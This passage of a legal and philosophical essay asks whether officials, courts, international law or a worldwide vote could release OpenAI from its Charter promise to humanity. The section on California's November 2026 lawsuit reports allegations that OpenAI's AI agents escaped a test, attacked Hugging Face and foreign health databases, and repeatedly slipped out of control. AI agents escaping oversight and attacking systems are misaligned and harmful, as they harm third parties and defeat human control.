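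The court's requirement that somebody weigh the harm would be easier for a lab to meet and for outsiders to check. Applied to OpenAI, it would require the board to examine how continuing to race could harm the public, record its reasons, and reconsider when the evidence changed. The stop-and-assist commitment is stricter, because once its condition was met, a board that weighed the harm carefully and then chose to race would still have broken it.

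## Duties owed to everyone in international law

A public trust protects the people of one state, but international law also recognises duties that every state owes to the international community as a whole. Lawyers call these erga omnes duties, from the Latin for "towards all". They are the closest legal parallel to OpenAI's duty "to humanity", although that community consists of states, not people.

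### Who may complain of a breach

Memeti traces the idea of duties owed to everyone to two paragraphs of the 1970 Barcelona Traction judgment by the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The case concerned a Canadian company that supplied power in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The International Court dismissed the case because the injury was to the company, so Canada was the state entitled to complain. It contrasted Spain's duties in that case with duties that concern every state because the rights involved are so important. Its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination.

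These remarks did not affect the result, and it was unclear what they meant in practice. Only four years earlier, the Court had rejected Ethiopia and Liberia's challenge to South Africa's rule over what is now Namibia, holding that the two countries had no legal right or interest of their own in the matter.

In *Belgium v Senegal* (2012), Belgium sued to make Senegal try or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of torture, who had lived in Senegal since 1990. The Court held that every party to the Convention against Torture has an interest in the other parties' compliance, so Belgium could sue without showing a special interest of its own. Duties that a state owes to all the other parties to a treaty, rather than to all states, are called erga omnes partes. The Court told Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him, and a special court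 in Dakar convicted him in 2016.

The Gambia relied on the same reasoning in 2019, when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Bangladesh had taken in huge numbers of refugees, while The Gambia is thousands of miles away. The International Court of Justice held in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) that The Gambia could still bring the case, because any party to the Genocide Convention may complain, whatever the nationality of the victims.

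On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled against Myanmar. In *Standing Is Not Representation*, Bajpai (2026) gives the vote on genocide as nine to six. In *Repairing a Genocide*, Moffett (2026) calls the judgment the first to find a state directly responsible for genocide. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, a summary by the UN's investigators for Myanmar, Myanmar must let displaced Rohingya return safely and must compensate the group and its members. It has two years to report on the steps it has taken, and a later phase of the case will settle the amount of compensation.

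EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) notes that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not injured. The Gambia asked for it in the interest of the victims. It did not get everything it wanted, because the Court considered an order granting citizenship to all Rohingya "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate.

The Gambia can therefore enforce a duty that benefits other people. Its right to sue comes from its interest in having the Genocide Convention obeyed, but the Rohingya never authorised it to give up what Myanmar owes them, for example by dropping the demand for compensation in exchange for a trade deal. Bajpai's title makes the same distinction. Moffett says reparations recognise victims as right-holders, which would be hard to reconcile with letting a distant government give up those rights.

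### Duties that states cannot set aside

Lawyers often discuss erga omnes duties together with peremptory norms, rules that states cannot set aside by agreement. "Erga omnes" concerns to whom a state owes a duty, while "peremptory" concerns whether states can make an exception to it.

Suppose Ruth promises everyone on her street that she will keep her dog on a lead. She owes this to all of them, but they could release her if they all agreed. An employer owes the minimum wage to a single worker, yet that worker cannot agree to accept less. So the number of people a duty is owed to does not determine whether it can be set aside.

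Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. A treaty in which two governments allowed each other to trade in slaves would have no legal force, even if both had agreed freely. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted conclusions on how to identify such norms. The Commission listed eight examples, including the bans on genocide, torture and slavery, and said the list was not complete.

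The Commission also concluded that every peremptory norm creates duties owed to the international community as a whole, known as erga omnes duties. Not all erga omnes duties come from peremptory norms, however. The Commission's commentary suggests that rules about shared spaces, such as the deep seabed, may also create them.

Under Article 53, a later peremptory norm can modify an existing one, and the Commission says that recognising such a norm takes "a very large and representative majority of States". So the community of states can replace a rule that no state can excuse another from following. If a lab's promise worked this way, no single government could release the lab, but a broad enough decision by the whole community might. States have made law together for centuries, but humanity as a whole has no settled way of making such a decision.

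### Consent and waiver between states

In 2001 the International Law Commission completed its articles on state responsibility, which set out what follows when a state breaks international law. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Four of the articles show who can release a state from a duty.

- **Article 20** covers consent to an act. If one state validly consents to what another does, the act is not wrongful in relation to the consenting state, as long as it stays within the limits of the consent.
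- **Article 26** makes an exception for peremptory norms. Neither consent nor any other excuse in that part of the articles can justify breaching one.
- **Article 45** covers waiver after a breach. In the words of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), nobody may invoke a state's responsibility if the injured state "has validly waived the claim", or has by its conduct accepted that the claim has lapsed.
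- **Article 48** lets states that were not injured complain about a breach of a duty owed to the whole community, or to a group they belong to. They may demand that the breach stop, and may claim reparation for the injured state or the beneficiaries.

Under the Commission's commentary on Article 45, an injured state cannot end the matter for everyone if the breach is of a peremptory norm, although the article read alone might seem to allow it. Such a breach concerns the whole community, so the injured state's waiver does not prevent other states from pressing that concern. The same reasoning plausibly applies to other duties owed to all, because Article 48 gives each state its own right to complain.

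Suppose a large industrial state breaks a duty to protect the climate, and rising seas destroy an island state's harbour. The island accepts $2 billion and waives its claim. It cannot come back for more money, but Kenya can still demand that the industrial state cut its emissions. The effect of consent and waiver depends on the kind of duty:

| Kind of duty | Can the injured state consent beforehand? | Can it waive its own claim afterwards? | Can other states still complain? |
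|---|---|---|---|
| Owed to one state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owed to all, not peremptory | Yes, for itself | Yes | Yes |
| Peremptory | No | Probably | Yes |

(Consent can still matter to whether anyone has broken a peremptory norm at all. A state that invites foreign troops onto its territory is not the victim of aggression.)

These rules are almost the reverse of the American contract rule, which lets any joint promisee release the promisor on behalf of all. Under Article 48, any member of the community can complain, but none can give up the others' right to complain. This suits a promise like OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment much better than the American rule does.

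A strict will theorist could object that a state which can only complain does not control the duty, and so has no claim. But each state has some control, since it decides whether to sue. All states together could presumably also agree to abandon an erga omnes duty that was not peremptory, though no single state could give it up on behalf of the others.

A state can sometimes break a duty without being released from it. Under Article 25, it may plead necessity if the breach is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if the breach does not seriously harm an essential interest of the states it owes the duty to, or of the international community. Article 26 rules out this plea for peremptory norms. Once the emergency ends, the state must obey the rule again, and under Article 27 it may still have to pay compensation. This closely resembles a justified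 breach. A lab that found its commitment had become dangerous could make a similar argument, but it would have to show that the danger was real and that no less drastic step would avert it.

### France's promise to stop testing

States usually acquire duties to the world through treaties or custom, but they can also acquire them by making a public promise. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. While the case was pending, the French president and ministers announced that the tests planned for 1974 would be the last in the atmosphere. In December 1974 the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide.

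The Court did not require any other state to accept the promise, or even reply to it, because France had addressed the world publicly and had meant to be bound. The Court also held that the promise did not implicitly allow France to reconsider it arbitrarily.

OpenAI likewise published its Charter to the world and reserved no right to amend it. If uptake is unnecessary when a president speaks to all states, it is harder to argue that a company's promise requires it. But a president has recognised authority to bind a country, and other governments could hear the promise and protest if France broke it. The Court also looked for an intention to be legally bound, which is hard to find in a company's statement of principles. France's promise was also limited to its wording. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case, but the Court refused because the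 earlier case had concerned atmospheric tests.

### The seabed that belongs to "mankind as a whole"

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea goes further than any of these rules by naming humanity as the holder of rights and giving it a representative. It covers the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, about half of the ocean floor, which it calls the Area. Parts of the Area are strewn with potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese.

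Article 137 sets out who has rights over these minerals:

1. No state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area or its resources, and no state, company or person may appropriate any part of it.
2. All rights in the resources belong to "mankind as a whole", and the International Seabed Authority, an organisation based in Jamaica, acts on its behalf.
3. The resources are "not subject to alienation", so nobody can transfer ownership of them while they are in the seabed. A miner may sell minerals it has recovered, but only under the Convention and the Authority's rules.
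4. Nobody may claim or acquire rights to recovered minerals in any other way, and states must not recognise such claims.

The Convention thus gives humanity a representative it otherwise lacks, the Authority, and limits what the Authority can do. It can license a company to explore or mine the seabed, but cannot give the company the seabed itself. Field made a similar distinction when he allowed Illinois to grant parcels of its lake bed but not the whole harbour.

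The Convention's parties also agreed, in Article 311, never to amend the basic principle that the Area is "the common heritage of mankind" or join an agreement that departs from it. In 1994 they kept the principle but rewrote much of the mining system, partly to win over industrial countries. As with a lab's mission, people may disagree about when a change in how a goal is pursued becomes a change in the goal itself.

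The Authority is still an imperfect representative of humanity. Only its members, which are states and the European Union, vote on its decisions. The United States has never joined, and some member governments also sponsor companies that want to mine. The treaty that created mankind's rights also gave the Authority its power to act for mankind. OpenAI named humanity in its Charter but gave nobody a similar power to act on humanity's behalf.

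In a 2011 advisory opinion, the Law of the Sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber considered who could claim compensation for damage to the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. It thought the International Seabed Authority's role might imply a power to claim on mankind's behalf. Each member state might also be able to claim alongside the Authority, it thought, because the duty to protect the environment there is owed to everyone (erga omnes).

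### The American challenge

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for American companies to mine the seabed, including in international waters. The order relied on a 1980 American statute, not the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to mine in international waters. Leticia Carvalho, secretary-general of the International Seabed Authority, objected that no state may authorise mining there outside the Convention's system, including states that have not joined it. In July 2025 the Authority's council ordered an inquiry into whether companies holding exploration contracts with the Authority were breaching them.

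The United States argues that a treaty cannot bind a state that never agreed to it. That is generally true, so the Authority's defenders must show that its rules also bind non-members as customary law. They can point out that the United States voted in 1970 for a UN declaration calling the seabed the common heritage of mankind. Their case seems stronger for the ban on claiming ownership than for the Authority's exclusive power to license mining. The 1980 statute disclaims any American ownership of the deep seabed, but the United States has long maintained that its companies may mine there as one of the freedoms of the high seas.

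Calling the duty erga omnes establishes who could complain about a breach, but it does not settle this dispute, because the United States denies that it has the duty at all. If the common heritage principle were a peremptory norm, long-standing objection would be no defence, but the principle is not among the Commission's eight examples of such norms.

The first licences now seem close. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American agency in charge, has certified the subsidiary's application to explore, which is a step towards a licence, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). Conservation groups sued on 30 September 2026, arguing that the agency had not let the public see studies of the likely effects. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company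 Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported on 9 November that the company expected a decision by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit.

That application is separate from the leases described in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026). Those leases cover 31.5 million acres of American federal waters, where Article 137 does not apply.

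An American permit to mine the deep seabed would not release anyone from a duty to mankind. If Article 137 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea binds the United States, the United States has no authority to grant the permit. If Article 137 does not bind it, the United States had no such duty to be released from. In either case, the Convention's members would have to refuse to recognise the company's title to the minerals, so a refinery in a member state might be unable to buy them lawfully. How much protection this gives will depend on whether those governments are willing to turn the minerals away.

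### The climate opinion and later generations

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are not binding, but they carry great weight. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* reports the Court's unanimous view that states' duties to protect the climate from greenhouse gases are owed erga omnes, or to all. These include the customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders. A state can therefore complain about another's emissions even if its own territory is barely affected.

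The UN General Assembly had also asked about the consequences for "peoples and individuals of the present and future generations" (quoted in Earth.Org's *ICJ Advisory Opinion*). The Court said states should take account of later generations' interests when they decide how to meet their duties. But it treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and did not find that future people have a separate legal claim. It said that whether individuals can bring a case depends on the particular treaties that protect them.

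Near the end of the opinion, the Court called for changes that would secure a future for "ourselves and those who are yet to come", a passage quoted in A&O Shearman's *The ICJ and the climate crisis*. On the Court's approach, people in 2090 are beneficiaries of duties that states owe one another now. This protects them without anyone having to show that a person can hold a claim before birth. But they depend on living governments, which could neglect to enforce those duties or agree to weaken them.

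### How these duties could reach a lab

International law imposes almost all of these duties on states. OpenAI is not a party to any of the treaties, and no state could take it to the International Court of Justice for breaking the OpenAI Charter. The Convention's ban on appropriating the seabed mentions companies but relies on states to enforce it. A company needs a member state's sponsorship to get a contract from the Authority, and the sponsor must take reasonable steps to make the company obey the rules.

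Under the climate opinion, likewise, a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate its companies' emissions with due diligence, meaning the care that a well-run government would take given the risk, but it is not automatically responsible for everything they emit. By analogy, the United States might breach a duty to other states if it knew that an American lab was about to run a serious risk of causing a disaster abroad and did nothing.

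That analogy is untested. The duty to prevent harm across borders developed mainly to deal with pollution and other physical damage, and it might more easily cover an AI system that helped someone release a pathogen than one that wiped out jobs or helped a government stay in power. Due diligence also requires effort rather than success, so the United States could probably meet it through careful testing and inspection without making OpenAI stop competing with anyone.

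Even if the duty applied, the United States, not OpenAI, would owe it to other states. If every government waived its complaint against the United States, that would not by itself release OpenAI from a promise it had made to humanity.

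## Whether a regulator, a government or a court could release a lab

Governments also license AI labs, sue them and sometimes bargain with them. Whether any of this can end a lab's obligation to humanity depends on the difference between a permission and a release.

Suppose Ruth promises Omar that she will never add a second storey to her house, because it would shade his vegetable garden. Two years later the local council grants her planning permission. She can now build without risking a fine, but the permission does not release her from her promise, so she still has a duty to Omar not to build. The council decided only that her plans met its rules.

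Most official decisions in a lab's favour are permissions of this kind. A regulator that clears a new model for sale or drops an investigation is only agreeing not to obstruct the lab.

A government can also forbid a lab to keep its promise. If a Chinese company met the condition of OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment, American export controls might make it illegal for OpenAI to help. That would be a good excuse for not assisting, but OpenAI could still lawfully stop competing, so the other half of the commitment would be unaffected. Congress could go further and order OpenAI to keep competing. Obeying might be a justified breach, though the justification would be much weaker if OpenAI had lobbied for the order.

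### What a representative needs

A representative can sometimes release a promisor, as a relative with a power of attorney might release Ruth while Omar is in a coma. For such a release to be valid, four conditions should hold:

1. The people who hold the claim, or a rule that binds them, gave the representative authority to act for them.
2. That authority extends to giving up this claim, and not only to protecting it.
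3. The representative knows the facts that matter, including what the promisor has done and plans to do.
4. The representative has no conflict of interest with the people who hold the claim.

For people who cannot consent at all, such as the unborn, English trust law adds that the change must benefit them.

A national regulator does badly on this test. The United States has about 340 million people, roughly 4 per cent of humanity, and the rest have given its government no authority to act for them. On the distributive reading, the government could at most release OpenAI from what the company owes Americans, and OpenAI would still owe it to everyone else to stop racing. On the collective reading, the government would be acting on behalf of all humanity while representing only a small part of it.

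The government's authority over Americans' own claims is also doubtful, since people who elect a government to make laws do not authorize it to forgive promises that others have made to them. A regulator also gets much of its information about a lab from the lab itself. The country where a lab has its headquarters gains jobs, tax revenue and perhaps military power if that lab wins a race, while every country shares the danger.

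### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring is the best real test because one of the officials who reviewed it, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings, legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired a financial adviser, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

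In its memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI undertook, among other things, that:

- the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors and could remove them, for as long as it kept a special class of shares;
- the directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, in matters of safety and security;
- a safety committee of the nonprofit could halt the launch of a model even if the model met OpenAI's own risk thresholds;
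- within a year, at least one nonprofit director besides the committee's chair would sit only on the nonprofit's board;
- the company would publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, and its senior staff would be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Jennings obtained similar commitments. In return, both officials gave up their opportunity to object to the restructuring. Bonta agreed not to object provided that OpenAI had left no material facts out of what it told his office, and that nothing important had changed since. He kept his other powers under the memorandum, in which he "expressly reserves all rights and waives none". The memorandum has no effect on any other case, and a San Francisco court can decide disputes about it.

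Since OpenAI and the attorney general can end the memorandum by agreement, they could presumably rewrite it too. OpenAI must give notice before it changes the company's mission or the safety committee's powers, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent to either change. It also does not require anyone to consult the beneficiaries.

The restructuring itself changed a good deal. The campaigners of Not For Private Gain compared OpenAI's structure before and after it:

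| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | In all decisions | In safety and security decisions |
| The nonprofit's control | Managed the business | Appoints directors and approves safety decisions |
| Control of AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |
| Profits above a cap | All to the nonprofit | No cap; the nonprofit owns 26 per cent of the company |
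| Stop-and-assist commitment | In the Charter | In the Charter |

The nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaigners fear this will tempt the nonprofit to favour speed over caution.

### How OpenAI complied in the first year

*OpenAI Report Card*, in which advocates graded OpenAI a year later, found that it had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board in September 2026, so two of its 11 directors now sit on that board alone. The advocates complain that OpenAI did this at the last minute, which seems unfair, since it was about six weeks early. They have a stronger complaint about the other nine directors, who have to supervise a company whose board they also sit on. Route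 Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) had already identified this overlap as a big question when the agreement was new.

The advocates also criticise OpenAI for closing four safety teams, but they say the closures took place over roughly two years, so some probably came before the agreement. The memorandum sets no standard for staffing the nonprofit's safety committee, though the advocates say it requires the nonprofit to staff the committee properly. It does give the committee powers and entitle the nonprofit to resources it reasonably needs.

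OpenAI seems to have done what it agreed to do about its board, at least. Outsiders can less easily tell whether the nonprofit controls the company. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days, which somewhat supports Weissman's view.

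### Release, modification or forbearance

Someone could argue that the two attorneys general released OpenAI from its promises. Jennings represents the beneficiaries, and she agreed not to object to a plan that removed the cap on profits and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. If OpenAI had promised those things to humanity, then humanity's legal representative released it from that promise. Elon Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, seems to have feared that people would read the agreement that way. In Bloomberg's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025), he objects that the attorneys general "cannot sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" by making a deal.

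But neither official claimed to end a duty to humanity, and Bonta expressly waived nothing. The memorandum confirms that the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to its "public beneficiaries". If those beneficiaries are all of humanity, as Delaware holds, the officials restated the duty they are supposed to have released.

It is more plausible that the attorneys general modified OpenAI's duties. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they won, and exchanging old protections for new ones resembles the bargain in *Swan*, where a possible future child lost one right but gained overall. A statute let the judge in that case consent for the child, but it is not clear that Jennings has any similar power to trade away what a promisor owes the beneficiaries. California and Delaware together have about 40 million people, half of one per cent of humanity, and nobody else can vote in either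 attorney general's election.

The officials also had interests that the rest of humanity does not share. In the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California, and the opening paragraphs mention thousands of jobs and state tax revenue. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists staying in the state among OpenAI's concessions, alongside safety. In *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), Delaware's Senator Chris Coons welcomed the result because it kept a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control. None of this suggests bad faith, and a state official ought to care about jobs in the state, but people in other countries could reasonably want a different negotiator.

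The officials may also have lacked information. In May 2026 the coalition EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports. The coalition was concerned about a contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman and other OpenAI leaders hold shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. OpenAI signed the contract about two months after the memorandum, so whether it withheld details would depend largely on what it was already planning in October. If it did leave out material facts, Bonta's agreement not to object would no longer hold under its own conditions.

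Forbearance, which means choosing not to enforce something, best describes what the officials did. Suppose a residents' association agrees not to oppose Ruth's second storey if she plants a hedge. The association can later excuse her from planting it, because she made that promise to the association. But Omar never gave the association any power over his claim, so he can still hold Ruth to what she promised him. Bonta and Jennings likewise declined to use one legal power on one occasion and obtained new promises in return. They can release OpenAI from those new promises, but not from any it had already made to humanity.

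### Musk v. OpenAI

A court can decide with authority what a lab owes in law, so it may be better placed than an official to release the lab from a promise. But winning in court doesn't always release a lab, because it can win without the judge deciding whether it broke the promise, as OpenAI did against Musk.

Musk sued as a donor, not as humanity's representative. He had asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, but the state refused, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). In its later request for judgment without a trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers let the charitable trust claim go ahead, although she found the evidence unclear. Musk claimed he had attached two terms to his gifts, that OpenAI would be open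 source and that it would remain a nonprofit (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*), but neither term required OpenAI to stop racing.

The trial lasted three weeks. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and answered only the first question on their form, whether Musk had sued in time, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) explains that the verdict was advisory, but that the judge agreed with it and dismissed the claims as "untimely". The time limit for suing was three years.

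A time limit on lawsuits protects people from having to defend themselves after memories have faded and documents have disappeared. It ends the legal remedy but leaves the moral duty in place. If Ruth borrows £500 from Omar and he waits too long to sue, a court will refuse to make her pay, but she still morally owes him the money. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* similarly describes the verdict as "a statement about timing, not purpose". The jury also did not consider when anyone other than Musk should have sued.

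Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No appeal ruling is known as of early December 2026. An appeal would probably concern when Musk should have realised that OpenAI had changed, so even if he won, that might only reopen the case.

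Courts have one power that comes closer to a release. Under a doctrine called cy pres, from an old French phrase for "as near as possible", American courts can change a charity's purpose if the original one has become impossible or impracticable. If a hospital fund exists to treat a disease that has been wiped out, a judge might redirect the money to a similar disease. A court could in principle use the doctrine to adapt the purpose of OpenAI's nonprofit. But the doctrine governs what a charity does with its assets, and the new purpose has to stay close to the old one. It would not easily cover the stop-and-assist commitment, because stopping would be expensive for OpenAI but not impossible.

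### The lawsuits of November 2026

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, which confirms that the state had not given up its powers a year earlier. The plaintiff in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is "the People of the State of California", and the defendants include the nonprofit as well as the company. Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In July, hundreds of its AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so it does not need to show that OpenAI made anyone a promise.

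Two of the allegations bear on whether California could release OpenAI on humanity's behalf. Bonta says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his office details of the incidents. If that is true, the official who supervises OpenAI most closely does not know enough to excuse the company. Bonta also says the agents attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The patients in those databases are not Californians, and a settlement between California and OpenAI could not give up their complaints for them.

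Other American states keep their own powers. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* describes the suit as serving "the public interest". A settlement with Bonta would not by itself end Florida's case, let alone a claim held by someone in Kenya.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits brought a broader case a few days before California did. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Earlier, Public Citizen's *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* had urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI still deserved nonprofit status.

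The nonprofits want to protect everyone, but they have no authority to act on everyone's behalf. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices, which requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost their own money or property. The attorney general can sue under the same law for the people of the state without showing such a loss. If the nonprofits settled, they would give up their own case. If they lost, their claim under one state's business law would fail, but any promise the labs had made to humanity would be unaffected.

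### The case for state authority

A defender of state authority could object that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody has ever received authority from eight billion people, and humanity will not have a better representative soon. Governments at least have courts and investigators, and voters can remove them. If no state may release a lab from a commitment that has become dangerous, the lab's own board will decide whether to break it, and the board has a far worse conflict of interest than Bonta or Jennings.

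States also routinely end private claims without asking the people who hold them. A bankruptcy court can cancel what a failed company owes to thousands of creditors, including foreigners who never voted for the legislature that wrote the law. Without this power, old debts would prevent many people and companies from ever starting again. Perhaps a state could cancel an outdated promise to humanity in the same way, after a public hearing and in return for new safeguards.

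This is a good argument for letting states intervene, and bankruptcy shows that a state can sometimes end a legal claim without the holder's consent. But foreign courts do not always accept the result. English courts, for example, generally hold that a foreign bankruptcy cannot cancel a debt governed by English law unless the creditor took part in the proceedings. Creditors have also chosen to do business with the debtor and usually get a share of whatever is left, whereas most of humanity has never chosen to deal with OpenAI and would get nothing if an American court cancelled the company's commitments. Many people would also think that a bankrupt who later became rich ought to repay old friends, even though the law no longer required it.

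The argument also overlooks that a lab could justifiably change course even if no one could release it from its promise. If OpenAI's commitment became dangerous in 2030, Congress could forbid OpenAI to keep it, or a regulator could examine the evidence and approve a different course. OpenAI could then break the commitment, and the official decision would make it much easier to believe that the breach was justified. People in other countries would still have their claims, so they could ask for an explanation or compensation if the American officials were wrong.

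## Whether a public vote could release a lab

A public official who tried to release OpenAI would be acting for billions of people who never chose her. In a worldwide vote, those people could decide for themselves, so nobody would have to show that California or Delaware had authority over a farmer in Peru. Many voters would also live in countries that gain nothing if OpenAI wins a race, so they would not share a state official's conflict of interest.

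If every voter chose to release OpenAI, the company could fairly say that everyone able to vote had excused it. But billions of people will never be unanimous, so a vote would help a lab only if the majority could release it on behalf of those who voted no.

### The argument for release by majority

A defender of majority release could argue as follows:

1. Humanity holds a single claim to what OpenAI promised.
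2. A group can give up a claim it holds if it decides to do so by a fair procedure.
3. A majority vote open to everyone is a fair procedure.
4. So a majority of humanity can release OpenAI.

The argument depends on the collective reading of "all of humanity", since on the distributive reading those who voted no would keep their claims.

Even if humanity holds a single claim, counting votes honestly does not by itself make the result humanity's decision. Suppose a newspaper runs a careful poll on whether Britain should forgive a debt that another country owes it, and 60 per cent say yes. The other country still owes the money, because no British law lets a newspaper poll cancel a debt. A worldwide vote on whether to release OpenAI from its promise would be much like this poll unless people had first agreed to be bound by it. Someone would then have to decide who takes part in that agreement.

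### Who would get a vote

Voters cannot settle who may vote, because someone must already have decided who may vote on that question. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose the United States held a referendum on releasing OpenAI from a promise to humanity, and Canadians complained that they had been left out. Americans could first vote on whether to include Canadians, but they would have to decide whether Canadians could take part in that vote too. Goodin's *Proximity Principle, Adieu* quotes the political theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that even an impeccable vote depends on "previous and inescapably undemocratic decisions" about who belongs to the community.

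In *Who Should Decide?*, Valentini describes three main principles for who should have a say in a decision. The all-affected principle gives a say to all and only the people the decision affects. The all-subjected principle gives it to those who are subject to the decision, as citizens are to a law. The affinity principle gives it to those who share a nationality or culture. Only the all-affected principle clearly gives humanity a vote on releasing OpenAI from its promise, because a release would not require anyone else to obey anything and humanity has no common nationality.

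Goodin argues that the all-affected principle now reaches people all over the world. It once made sense for people who lived near one another to vote together, because they dealt with one another more often, more deeply and on more subjects than they did with strangers. But distance mattered only as a guide to those dealings, and it is no longer a good one. One country's wars or farm exports can change the lives of people on another continent, so those people should have a say in those policies. He had also argued in 2007 that we often cannot tell whom a decision will affect until we know which option wins. That is a reason to include everyone the decision might affect, which for a decision about AGI is everybody.

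He would keep countries and add a tier of government, with limited powers, in which people vote on matters that affect them across borders.

Critics doubt that the principle can settle who should vote. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle satisfactory, and thinks we must decide who votes together with where the decision applies and which issues people may vote on. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* calls the boundary problem "an analytical distraction" in thinking about global reform. That seems partly right, because a world body that prevented AI disasters could be worth having even if nobody found the correct theory of who should elect it.

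The boundary problem is also less severe for a promise than for a state, because the promisor has already named the promisees. If OpenAI owes its duty to all of humanity, then all of humanity is the group whose answer matters. Being affected by a release does not entitle anyone to a say in it. If Omar releases Ruth from her promise to drive his mother to the hospital, the hospital café loses a customer, but he doesn't need the café's agreement.

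Many of the promisees could not vote, however, including children and people not yet born. Suppose 60 per cent of the world's adults voted and 51 per cent of them favoured a release. Those in favour would make up less than a quarter of the people alive.

### Equal votes and unequal stakes

We usually think it fair to give each person one vote, even though some people have much more at stake than others. Goodin explains this by noting that elected representatives decide many issues. A farmer may care most about water and a parent about schools, but across all the issues their stakes should roughly balance. He doubts that stakes balance this way for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board.

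A referendum on releasing OpenAI from its promise would also have a single purpose. Suppose that, out of every hundred voters, 60 would gain $100 a year from faster AI and 40 would lose $5,000 a year. With equal votes, the release would pass by 60 to 40. If votes were in proportion to what each person stood to gain or lose, the 60 winners would have about 3 per cent of the votes and the release would fail.

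If people get more votes by having more at stake, they will exaggerate their stakes. Goodin thinks we would need an independent measure of people's stakes, and nobody has one for the effects of AGI. He prefers equal votes in a body that decides a wide range of matters. A standing world assembly on AI might therefore treat minorities more fairly than a single referendum, since people who lost one vote could hope to win others.

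### What a majority can give up

Omar lends his 31-member rowing club £2,000 to mend the boathouse roof. At the next meeting, the other 30 members vote that the club need not repay him. They gave proper notice and Omar had a vote, but the club still owes him the money. The same 30 members could have closed the boathouse on Sundays against his wishes. They could also have forgiven a £2,000 loan from the club to Ruth, because that claim would have belonged to the club.

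A majority can therefore settle a group's policy and give up the group's own claims, but it cannot give up a claim that belongs to one member. Goodin accepts a similar limit on democratic government. He thinks some things "should not be decided by a vote", though he leaves open exactly which.

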